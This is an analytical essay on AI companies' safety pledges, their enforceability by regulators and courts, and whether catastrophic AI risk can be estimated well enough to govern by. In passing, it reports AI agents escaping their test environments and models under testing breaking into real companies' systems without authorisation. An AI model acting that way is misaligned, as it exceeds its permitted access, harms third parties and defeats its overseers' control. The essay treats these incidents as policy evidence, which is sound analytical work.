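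| Promise | States a level of risk? | Could an outsider identify a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Develop technology "safely" | No | Only in extreme cases |
| Keep severe risks at an "acceptable level" | No | Only in extreme cases |
| Hire an outside auditor by 31 December | No | Yes |
| Publish safety test results with each new model | No | Yes |
| Keep the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack below 1 in 10,000, by the company's own estimate | Yes | Only if the company reveals how it made the estimate |

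When a company breaks a clear promise, people can notice even if the promise included no probability. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI had committed to sharing its evaluation results but released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them.

Courts have also long applied unquantified standards such as "reasonable care." In *The T.J. Hooper*, a US case from 1932, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm off the Atlantic coast. Neither tug had a working radio, so the crews missed the weather reports that would have sent them into port. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but the court held the owner liable anyway, without having to decide how many sinkings a year would be tolerable. It reasoned that a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

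Critics can rightly answer that a court decides what counts as reasonable care, whereas an AI company decides for itself what counts as safe. But this implies that an outside judge can provide much of the constraint they want from a number. The critics do have some support from *LabMD v FTC* (2018), where even judges found a standard too vague. The FTC had ordered LabMD, a medical testing company, to set up a reasonable data security programme. A federal appeals court threw out the order because it did not tell the company specifically what to do or stop doing.

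The critics' reply about auditors is more convincing. A company can keep every checkable promise it has made and still release a dangerous model. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, quotes Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who thinks outside testers can find flaws but cannot by themselves change what companies do. She wants measurement standards, a duty to fix deficiencies, and a way to tell relevant outsiders when a model fails a check. Otherwise, she warns, evaluation could become "a checkbox exercise".

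None of Bogen's remedies sets a limit on probability, although measurement standards would make such a limit easier to apply. The second step of the critics' argument therefore holds for promises as vague as "safely", but not for all promises without numbers. Clear promises about procedure do constrain companies, but they mostly don't limit the level of risk.

### What companies did after promising

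The best evidence on whether companies keep such promises concerns the commitments they made to the Biden White House starting in 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 requirements, using the original wording. They gave each of the 16 companies a point for every requirement that its own public documents showed it had met by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 per cent, and scores ranged from 13 per cent for Apple, which had signed only five months before the cutoff, to 83 per cent for OpenAI.

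A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise, because most of the commitments did not require companies to publish what they had done. The lowest average score was for protecting model weights from theft, and security teams have good reasons not to describe their defences. Wang and colleagues give this average as 17 per cent in one place and 23 per cent in another, because Palantir gets no marks in the first average and full marks in the second.

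Other zeros are harder to excuse. Eight of the 16 companies scored zero on their promise to reward outsiders for reporting weaknesses in their AI systems, for example by extending their existing bug bounties. A company has good reason to publicise such a reward, because it attracts reports only if people know about it.

The highest average, 92 per cent, was for watermarks and similar ways of identifying AI-generated sound and images, but it overstates what companies did. Half of them earned these points automatically because they made no models that produce sound or images.

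None of the 30 requirements states a level of risk, so the study also gives some idea of how much trouble vagueness alone causes. Two researchers independently scored every company and disagreed on 117 of the 480 scores, or about a quarter. Each score was either 0 or 1, so two people tossing coins would have disagreed on about half. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on ambiguous wording.

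One of the vaguest requirements was to protect children. Meta scored the point for working with child protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. It is much easier to check whether a bug bounty covers a company's AI systems. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify a goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it, but they do not ask for a probability.

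The study cannot show that the promises changed what companies did, because Wang and colleagues have no scores from before 2023 or for similar companies that never signed. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group scored higher because its business practices fitted the commitments better. Every company kept its promise to report what its models can do, but a company that wants customers would probably do that anyway.

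The Seoul commitments are slightly better evidence of an effect, because only a few companies had published a safety framework before 2024. The twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues scored are ten of the 16 original signatories plus Magic and Nvidia. Stelling and colleagues also name six companies that had promised a framework but not published one. Four of these were original signatories (Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI) and two were not (01.AI and MiniMax). The other two original signatories, IBM and Samsung, appear on neither list.

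The promise probably persuaded some companies to write a framework, although laws being prepared in Europe and California gave them another reason. It included no number for risk, but a company could clearly break it by publishing nothing. At least four of the original signatories did so and faced no penalty. A promise may have to be one that a company can clearly break in order to constrain it, as the critics claim in the first step of their argument, but that is not enough.

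### What regulators can do with a promise

Defenders of general pledges mostly reject that first step. They think a promise can affect a company through what other people do with it, even if no particular decision clearly breaks it. For example, employees can cite it when they argue with their managers, and legislators can use it as a draft. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told reporters that the White House accord was only a start, according to Duball.

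Pledges have influenced legislation. The Seoul signatories agreed to publish safety frameworks, and California then made it possible to fine large developers that violate theirs. Critics reply that such a law is as vague as the pledges it enforces. Stelling and colleagues see the prospect of fines as useful but note that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation.

In October 2026, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that the accord could be enforceable without any new law. The FTC can punish companies for deceiving consumers, so a company that publicly promises safety controls but does not build them may be breaking the law. Cato also suggests that courts could come to treat the accord's controls as standard practice, which would affect companies that never signed it. If something went wrong, the audits would help a court tell recklessness from an accident.

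Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, agrees in *A view from DC* that the FTC can enforce the accord. The wording might help the FTC argue that the companies wanted consumers to rely on the promise. The companies declared that the controls would give their customers and the public confidence in the technology, according to The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*.

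The FTC has also enforced promises without numbers. In 2012, it sued the hotel company Wyndham, whose privacy policy promised "commercially reasonable" efforts to protect customers' data. Hackers had broken into the company's systems three times, and the FTC alleged that Wyndham had stored card numbers in readable text and failed to use firewalls. Wyndham settled in 2015 and agreed to annual security audits.

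A company's own records can even give a vague promise a definite meaning. If a company tells customers that its model is safe while its engineers tell each other that it isn't, the FTC can argue deception without having to define safety. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face breach and that the company ignored them. Internal records of such concerns could matter more in court than the exact wording of a pledge.

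How far the FTC will go is uncertain. The law firm Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation* describes an agency that has cut back on cases about what AI products can do but still pursues companies for false statements about them. The FTC could therefore still bring a case about a broken promise. Zweifel-Keegan reports that it has opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, which reportedly covers the incidents in which AI agents escaped their test environments. But the Hugging Face breach happened before the companies signed the accord, so an investigation into it cannot show whether the accord is enforceable. When Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC.

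Critics can add that the law often constrains companies without any pledge. A class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach alleges that the company violated a California computer fraud law, which applies whether or not OpenAI promised to be safe.

Cato notes that the accord leaves open who would decide whether a company's controls are "robust", whether a good audit would protect the company from legal action, and whether the government would respond to a breach with a fine or with something closer to a ban on selling the product. Cato worries that the executive branch could punish companies without having to give much justification.

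An undefined word in a pledge gives discretion to whoever has the power to interpret it, which may be a lax company this year and a hostile government the next. This is a good reason to define the duty clearly, and one that companies should care about, though a clear list of required controls would define it as well as a number would.

The critics' first step therefore holds only if "constrains" means ruling out particular decisions. A pledge can be useful for governance even if it doesn't define what would clearly breach it, because a regulator, a court or a legislature can turn it into a definite requirement. Whether any of them will depends on politics and luck, and a company that signs such a pledge can reasonably hope that they won't.

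### Ambiguity on purpose

In *AI's Risky Business*, Budish (2021) defends ambiguity as an advantage. He reviewed 35 of the most significant sets of AI principles and found that about a third recommended managing risk, but none adequately explained how to measure it under uncertainty. He thinks policymakers have to choose between two approaches. One relies on risks that experts can calculate. The other also uses scientific data, but combines it with public discussion of what people value and fear.

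Budish prefers public discussion for new technologies because their risks are hard to quantify. The technologies change quickly, and methods of measuring their risks lag behind. People use them for many purposes, and the effects vary between groups and places. He quotes a 2008 article that reached a similar conclusion about nanotechnology. He thinks a precise figure would give a false impression of certainty and draw attention towards harms that are easy to count and away from questions of justice and fairness.

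Budish wants the people affected to help define the risks as well as the response, with training and other support so they can take part properly. He admits the process would be slow, messy and unpredictable.

Critics of company pledges could accept nearly all of this. A company that promises to be safe and then interprets the word in private has not held the discussion Budish recommends. He also complains that "risk management" is largely undefined in practice. His argument supports leaving the meaning of safety open while the public debates it, but not letting the company decide it alone.

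The objection that numbers hide disagreement is more persuasive for some harms than for others. People disagree deeply about what makes a hiring system fair, and a number could easily hide that disagreement. But they mostly agree that an engineered virus that kills a thousand people has done severe harm, so a limit on the probability of such an event would hide much less.

### Numbers that a company sets for itself

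Adding a probability and severity to a vague promise may not fix it, contrary to the third step of the critics' argument, because a company that chooses its own limit can choose a lenient one. For example, a promise to keep the yearly chance of a catastrophe below 1 in 10 would permit almost anything.

A company that also makes its own risk estimate has a second way to avoid being constrained. In the invented cyberattack example, the developer could meet its tolerance without changing the model, by assuming one serious attempt a year instead of ten. Since nobody knows the true number of attempts, the developer could probably find an expert to support either assumption. Someone who distrusts the company's judgement about the word "safe" has little reason to trust its estimate.

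Companies can also remove a number that becomes inconvenient. Version 2 of Google DeepMind's framework gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of AI progress as an example of dangerous acceleration, but version 3 referred only to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". xAI's draft framework set specific thresholds for what its models could do. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4 exceeded the hacking thresholds when it came out in July 2025, and xAI left the thresholds out of the final framework it published in August.

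These thresholds concerned capabilities and progress, but a company could drop a limit on probability just as easily. Stelling and colleagues accept that some of these changes may reflect learning, and that a company can strengthen its internal practices while simplifying what it publishes. Unless the company publishes its reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether this is what happened.

The critics' best reply is that people could see the changes. Outsiders knew that Grok 4 had passed xAI's draft thresholds because the thresholds were specific enough to check. If xAI had only promised to be careful, outsiders would have had nothing to compare the model with and could not have noticed the promise weakening. Similarly, a rival or a journalist can attack the assumption that criminals make only one attempt a year, but can do little with the bare statement that a model is safe. This reply works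 only if companies publish their assumptions, and it shows that numbers make a company's discretion easier to see, not that they remove it.

*Affirmative safety* avoids much of the problem by having a regulator, rather than companies, choose the kinds of harm and the highest acceptable risk for each. The developer would have to provide evidence that its risks were below those limits. The paper's examples include 1 in 100,000 for biological weapons made with AI and 1 in 1,000 for an unprecedented concentration of power. A developer would gain nothing by setting itself a lenient limit, and would have to persuade someone else that its estimate was sound.

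The paper offers these figures only as illustrations, but they show that a number does not guarantee precision. The paper gives no time period for them, and it describes the harm from biological weapons as "a major global security risk", which people could interpret in many ways. If the limit applied separately to each new model, a year with ten releases could carry about ten times as much risk as a year with one.

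In this proposal, much of the constraint that critics attribute to the number comes from the regulator. A regulator with the power to reject weak arguments can constrain a developer without any numerical limit, as Britain's offshore regulator does when it reviews a safety case. The number is useful for a different reason, because it shows the public how much risk the regulator has accepted on their behalf. People can object to 1 in 1,000 and ask for 1 in 100,000, and they can notice if the limit later becomes ten times looser.

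The third step is therefore only partly right. A number does not make a promise binding if the company controls both the limit and the estimate, and an outside judge or a more precise duty can make a promise partly binding without a number. A narrower version of the critics' conclusion still holds. A promise to develop AI safely does little to limit a company that interprets the promise itself, mainly because nobody else can decide that the company has broken it. An auditor, a deadline or a court can change that, but will not necessarily show how much danger remains after the company has kept its promise. A stated limit on risk could show this if people can trust the estimates they compare with it.

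## Can AI risk be estimated well enough to govern by?

Many people who want firm rules for AI companies doubt that anyone can estimate the risks well enough to write a limit into those rules. They have good reason to doubt estimates of the risk of human extinction, but less reason to doubt estimates of the risk of computer crime. Much of the confusion over risk estimates comes from treating the two alike.

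### No catastrophe to count

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, describe three ways for a forecaster to persuade a sceptic: counting past cases, reasoning from a theory, or asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgment.

Insurers estimate a driver's chance of a crash from the records of similar drivers. A different choice of "similar" might change the estimate by 20 per cent, a difference small enough for insurance to work. Extinction by AI has no comparable past cases. Some forecasters have used the extinction of animal species or the Industrial Revolution as comparisons, but neither shows whether developers will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

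Astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact larger than anyone has seen, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and have a theory of how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises. Nobody has a comparable theory of how technology will progress and how governments will respond.

The remaining basis for an estimate is judgment, but a forecaster's record is poor evidence of judgment about AI. Someone who predicts elections well may know nothing about superintelligence. Ordinary scoring also barely penalizes forecasters for overestimating the probability of rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor compare a perfect forecaster with one who differs only in never giving a probability below 1 per cent. With a common scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts to be 95 per cent sure that the perfect forecaster would score better.

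Their conclusion that such exaggeration is undetectable is too strong, because a test could focus on rare events. If someone gave a 1 per cent chance to each of 500 unrelated events and none of them happened, that would be good evidence that the forecasts were too high. But a good record on coups and floods would still be weak evidence of accuracy about AI.

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, made a similar point about chemical and biological weapons. Researchers had no examples of the feared systems to study, no case studies of attacks made with them, and no statistics on how often such attacks happen. He thought well-grounded numbers might be impossible until those systems existed.

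The usual reply is to estimate narrower risks, which has become easier since 2024 because some of them have now led to recorded incidents. Criminals have used AI agents for extortion, and models being tested have broken into real companies' systems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, asked a panel of experts to forecast cybercrime losses reported to the FBI. These losses rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert expected them to reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progressed slowly and $70 billion if it progressed rapidly. Anyone will be able to check such forecasts against the FBI's figures.

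Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of this kind. They republished their essay in 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, adding that Narayanan advises the panel and that estimates of extinction risk were no more rigorous than before.

However, adding up narrow estimates does not give the total risk, because nobody can be sure that they cover every route to disaster. Analysts also cannot extrapolate from small AI incidents to large ones as confidently as astronomers can from small asteroids to large ones, which obey the same physics. For example, analysts can learn little from a thousand cases of fraud about whether a model would escape human control.

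### Experts disagree about the odds

Published estimates of the probability of catastrophe from AI range from well under 1 per cent to 80 per cent. People in the industry call such a figure their "p(doom)", but Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some people use the term to mean human extinction, while others include lesser disasters.

The 2022 figures below come from a Forecasting Research Institute tournament that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, and the mid-2026 figures come from the institute's panel. AI Impacts' *FAQ* covers a 2023 survey of thousands of AI researchers. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Anthropic's head of alignment science, and International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes the Nobel laureate and neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Omni's *Forskare är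 splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* summarises the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet's survey, the source of the Nordic answers.

| Date | Who | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 | AI experts | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | Median 3%; middle half from 0.25% to 12% |
| Late 2022 | Expert forecasters | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | Median 0.38%; middle half from about 0 to 1% |
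| 2023 | AI researchers | Extinction or something similarly bad | Varied with the question | Median 5%; 10% on one wording |
| May–June 2026 | AI experts | AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people within five years | By 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| May–June 2026 | AI experts | AI-driven event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | By 2050 | Median 62% |
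| September 2026 | Anthropic's head of alignment science | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | Over 10% |
| September 2026 | Hinton | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" |
| November 2026 | 50 Nordic researchers and experts | Extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control | Before 2050 | From "low" to 60–80%; some declined to estimate |

Some of these figures are compatible, since one person could put the chance of an event that kills 50 people at 62 per cent and the chance of extinction at 0.38 per cent. The period an estimate covers also matters, and it is easy to misstate when repeating the estimate. Shendruk quotes the Anthropic researcher's estimate as "within the next decade", and a few lines later gives the deadline as 2030.

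Hinton's own figures also cover different periods. The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us* gives his earlier estimate as 10 to 20 per cent within 30 years. A steady 10 per cent a decade would be about 27 per cent over 30 years, so he appears to have become more worried. But he also told the BBC that "nobody knows how to estimate it", so the difference may not mean much.

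Definitions do not explain all the disagreement. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts and forecasters answered the same question and spent months trying to persuade each other, but the experts' median was still about eight times the forecasters'. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that people worried about AI and sceptics also barely moved towards each other. Their estimates of the probability of existential catastrophe were about 20 percentage points apart. The researchers expected one of the best short-term tests they could find to narrow that gap by only about one point.

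A single figure can also hide the forecaster's own uncertainty. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half.

A range is more honest than a single estimate, and it can be enough for a decision if every value in it leads to the same decision. The expert forecasters, who were the less worried group, gave a median estimate of 0.38 per cent for the death of nearly everyone by 2100, or about 1 in 20,000 a year. That is about five times the upper level of 1 in 100,000 a year that Britain's nuclear regulator sets for accidents that kill 100 or more people.

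The comparison is rough, since the nuclear limit applies to one site and the forecasts to a whole technology. A quarter of the forecasters gave figures close to zero, and Narayanan and Kapoor think even the median could be a vast overestimate. But anyone who accepts either group's median would conclude that the risk is far above what regulators normally allow.

People can still disagree about whether an estimate is high. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, described her own estimate of 15 per cent as optimistic. They would call someone an optimist only if that person's estimate were about a thousand times lower.

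### Estimates that suit the people who make them

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident. In an appendix to its report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures, and NASA's managers gave the very low ones.

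If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day and lost one about every 270 years. NASA lost Challenger on the programme's 25th mission. By the end of the programme in 2011, it had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

Feynman suggested that the managers may have wanted to reassure the government to protect their funding, or may have sincerely believed their figure because they communicated so badly with their engineers. Koessler and colleagues expect an AI company to face a similar temptation if it can release a model only after estimating that the risk is below a limit.

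They suggest that regulators check the company's estimates, or require it to use more assessors, including outsiders with different backgrounds. A company could also split a scenario into steps and give each to a different expert. For a biological attack, one expert might estimate the chance that a terrorist obtains a pathogen and another the chance that the terrorist manages to release it. An expert who sees only one step cannot easily tell which answer would bring the total below the limit. The company could still pick experts whose views it already knows, so someone else also needs to choose the experts.

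Bias can also push estimates up. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and that people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They add that a high p(doom) has become a sign of commitment in parts of the AI safety community. An estimator with no financial tie to a company may still have one of these biases, so a regulator would need estimators with different outlooks as well as different employers.

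The Challenger case gives a reason to state risks as numbers, although it is also often told as a warning about them. If the managers and engineers had both called the risk "low", they would have appeared to agree. Because they gave figures, people could see that their estimates differed by a factor of a thousand and could compare them with the record of earlier rockets.

### Harms without a common scale

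Suppose a government uses AI to decide who receives welfare payments, and it wrongly cuts off 1 claimant in 10,000 with no right of appeal. Officials can count the lost money more easily than they can measure the wrong done to someone who cannot challenge the decision. Most people would object to the missing appeal even if the error rate were lower.

Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that limits on risk reflect concern for overall welfare more than for individual liberties. They suggest that regulators might begin with harms that are relatively easy to measure, such as deaths. They add that regulators should not neglect discrimination, disinformation or disruption to society, but need to develop suitable measures for them first. But a regulator that starts with deaths could easily stop there, because it would have figures to report and would still lack measures for the other harms.

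Severity is often harder to quantify than probability. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert sees a roughly 25 per cent chance that two of them will have become authoritarian by 2040, as measured by a published index of democracy. That event is clearly defined and has an estimated probability, but no formula can show how many deaths would be equally bad.

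Regulators do not need such a formula if they set separate limits. They could cap the yearly chance of a disaster that kills 1,000 people and also require that people can appeal every welfare decision to a human, without deciding how many appeals are worth a life. Some duties should have no tolerated rate of violation. No court would excuse unlawful detention by the police on the grounds that it affected fewer than 1 in 100,000 people. Officials could still count how often an AI system led to a breach of such a duty, which would help them enforce it.

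### Failures that nobody has listed

An estimate can also be wrong because the analyst left something out. Touzet and colleagues distinguish estimation error, which comes from having too little data, from approximation error, which comes from a mismatch between the analyst's model and the world. More data usually reduces estimation error but will not remove approximation error.

They give the example of a calculation that treats each phishing attempt as independent of earlier ones. But attackers learn from failure, so after 100 failed attempts, the 101st may be much more likely to succeed. An analyst who missed this would underestimate the risk, however carefully they measured the first 100 attempts. Failing to think of a route to disaster at all is a more serious case of the same error.

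Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that forecasts of extinction will always be guesses, because a calculation cannot include the chance that it is wrong. Hansson's shipbuilder installs lifeboats for the same reason.

Where a record exists, analysts can reduce this problem by counting failures from every cause, including those the engineers did not foresee, which a sum of the known ways to fail would miss. Feynman's appendix cites a safety officer who found that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought special care might bring the figure below 1 in 100, but 1 in 1,000 was probably not achievable.

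AI developers have no record of catastrophes, but they could track how often serious incidents have causes that their risk models left out. If a company had 20 serious incidents in two years and its models had left out the causes of five, it would have good reason to treat its next risk estimate as too low, and some idea of how incomplete its models were. It would still have to guess how bad the missing dangers could be.

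Touzet and colleagues favour numerical estimates but do not claim that numbers are more accurate than words. They warn of "quantitative bias", the tendency to give too much weight to a figure because it looks precise. They favour calculations because analysts can attach a level of confidence to them, see which steps matter most and correct them when new evidence arrives. If a company publishes only the final figure, analysts outside the company cannot do this.

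### The estimate behind a refusal to estimate

A company that declines to estimate a risk still accepts some unstated level of it when it releases a model. In an example from Koessler and colleagues, a company might be accepting a 0.01 per cent increase in the chance that someone obtains a biological weapon.

An invented example shows how a decision implies a number. Suppose that delaying a medical model by a year would cost 10,000 lives, and that the model could contribute to a disaster that kills 10 million people. The delay saves more lives than it costs if it lowers the chance of the disaster by more than 1 in 1,000:

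10,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 0.001

If the company aims to save lives, releasing the model immediately makes sense only if the reduction would be smaller than that, and waiting only if it would be larger. Either way, the company is relying on a view about the size of the reduction, which outsiders cannot challenge until the company states it.

Describing the risk in words instead of numbers does not avoid the problem. In September 2026, Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on AI alignment, warned of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", as Chivers reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). A reader cannot tell from those words whether he and Hinton agree.

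Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a guess is not a sound basis for law just because somebody's behaviour implies it. They would be right, and an official who mistakes a guess for a measurement may do worse than one who admits ignorance. But they object only to using these forecasts in public policy, and they accept that forecasts may help companies make private decisions. They also want forecasters to explain their methods and evidence. A company could do so by publishing a wide range with its reasons, which would be more useful to its critics than publishing no estimate.

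### Estimates that inform decisions without making them

Koessler and colleagues propose using limits on risk mainly to help set capability thresholds. Risk is what people care about, but evaluators can test a model's abilities much more reliably than anyone can estimate its risk.

Suppose a regulator will accept an added risk of a major cyberattack of up to 1 in 10,000 a year. Suppose also that experts estimate the added risk at between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100,000 for a model that can find only well-known software flaws, and between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 for a model that can break into well-defended systems. Only the second range extends above the limit, so a cautious company would make breaking into well-defended systems its capability threshold. Its staff could then test each new model for that ability instead of repeating the whole estimate.

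This method can also make rules less strict. According to Koessler and colleagues, companies had focused more on whether a model's abilities could lead to disaster than on how likely that was. A company that ignores likelihood may restrict a model that criminals cannot reach, or one that existing defences can handle.

Risk estimates could also influence a release more directly. If an estimate exceeded the limit, the company might have to run more tests or notify its board or a regulator, who might be able to stop the release. But Koessler and colleagues do not want the estimate alone to decide. They would let a company keep a capability threshold that seems too lax if the capability has large benefits or the company has good reason to distrust the estimate.

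That flexibility is sensible while the estimates are poor, but it would also let a company ignore any estimate it disliked. The arrangement would constrain companies much more if they had to publish the estimate and their reasons for overriding it, or if the regulator could reject the override.

Better estimates would not settle how much risk to accept. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of other industries and countries in which the acceptable yearly likelihood of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. These limits differ by a factor of 100,000 even though the regulators had decades of data.

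Falling back on capability thresholds does not avoid the difficulty of measurement either. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, treats the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as a measuring instrument. Nobody can observe catastrophic risk directly, so the company used test results to sort its models into safety levels. Such an instrument should measure the right thing and give consistent results whoever uses it. Kasirzadeh found six obstacles:

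- Several models may be dangerous together even though each is below the threshold.
- AI may contribute to a disaster indirectly, for example by starting an arms race, while the policy counted only devastation "directly caused" by a model.
- The highest safety levels had no clear definition or upper limit.
- Anthropic gave no rigorous justification for the number of deaths or amount of damage that it counted as catastrophic.
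- Red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, depends on the testers' skill and cannot cover every use.
- Nobody was clearly accountable if a developer put a dangerous model at too low a level.

Anthropic's later trouble with its undefined higher levels supports the third criticism. A limit on total risk would help with the first criticism because it can cover the combined effect of many models, but it would not help with the fifth, since a risk estimate relies on the same tests.

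Later work, including the risk models for cyberattacks, has improved the methods more than the evidence. Touzet and colleagues also describe an alternative to exact figures that the British government already uses. Its National Risk Register places dangers as different as pandemics and cyberattacks in broad bands of likelihood and impact, so officials can compare two dangers without knowing the exact probability of either.

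In 2026, Ziosi and colleagues still found no stable scientific consensus on how to manage the risks of frontier AI. They distinguish problems that exist because the science is unsettled from problems that persist even though experts agree on what to do. Better estimates might help with the first kind, but unsettled science does not excuse a company that neglects an accepted precaution.

### When nobody has a credible estimate

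Sometimes even a wide range for the risk would be little more than a guess. A developer that has promised to build AI safely must then decide whether the promise allows it to go ahead or requires it to wait.

The best argument for going ahead is about the limits of state power. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal democracy should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A ban on the open release of AI models would deprive researchers and small companies of something valuable, and officials would owe them a better explanation than a forecaster's intuition. People who want the restriction should therefore have to justify their estimates. In the meantime, governments should choose policies that help even if the risk turns out to be negligible.

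Karnofsky warns that mature risk management for AI could take decades to develop, as it did in other industries. If developers had to wait for it, patients and workers would meanwhile go without AI's benefits, and researchers might never get the evidence they need, because some of it can come only from studying more capable systems.

The best argument for waiting is that a company can release a delayed model later, but nobody can undo an extinction. The developer also chooses to create the danger, knows most about it and expects to profit from it, while most of the people at risk have never agreed to it. Kasirzadeh suggests applying the precautionary principle to the more dangerous levels of AI. Under this principle, if an action might cause severe harm and scientists do not agree that it is safe, the people who propose it have to show that it is not harmful. Developers would then need wider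 safety margins, longer testing, and evidence of safety at each stage of a gradual release.

Scientists evidently do not agree that frontier AI is safe. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The survey does not prove that the danger is real, but the principle requires only a lack of consensus on safety.

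In a comment on AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander objected that uncertainty "cuts both ways", because if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or would make things worse. Englander was happy to choose policies that would help if the risk were negligible, but thought they should also help if it were high.

Precaution can be taken too far, because almost any action might conceivably lead to disaster, including a ban that leaves powerful AI in the hands of a few governments. The precautionary principle is useful only where there is a credible route to severe harm. Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison of extinction forecasts to an unsupported prediction that aliens will land is unfair to the case for caution. Developers are deliberately trying to build systems more capable than people, and existing models have already attacked real companies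 without authorisation.

Karnofsky wants companies to adopt rough commitments early and keep revising them, much as they release a product and then improve it, rather than wait for mature risk management or go ahead without rules. He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in the company, which would benefit from being allowed to continue. His approach suits harms that people can notice and repair, but it is much less reassuring about a disaster that could happen before the rules are revised.

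These arguments are partly about different questions. Narayanan and Kapoor are discussing when a government may forbid something, whereas a company that promises safety is making a claim about its own conduct. In risk management, "safe" means that the risk is tolerable, and a company without credible evidence about the risk cannot know whether it is tolerable. The company could honestly say that it does not know how dangerous its model is but thinks the benefits justify releasing it. The law might allow the release, but the company would not be keeping a promise to develop AI safely.

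A strong safety case that an independent reviewer accepts might be enough evidence, even without a probability. How strong the case needs to be depends on what could go wrong. A company can release a billing chatbot on modest evidence, watch for mistakes and correct them. It may not be able to correct mistakes with a system that could escape its control, so if it has promised to build such a system safely, it has to wait until it has the evidence.
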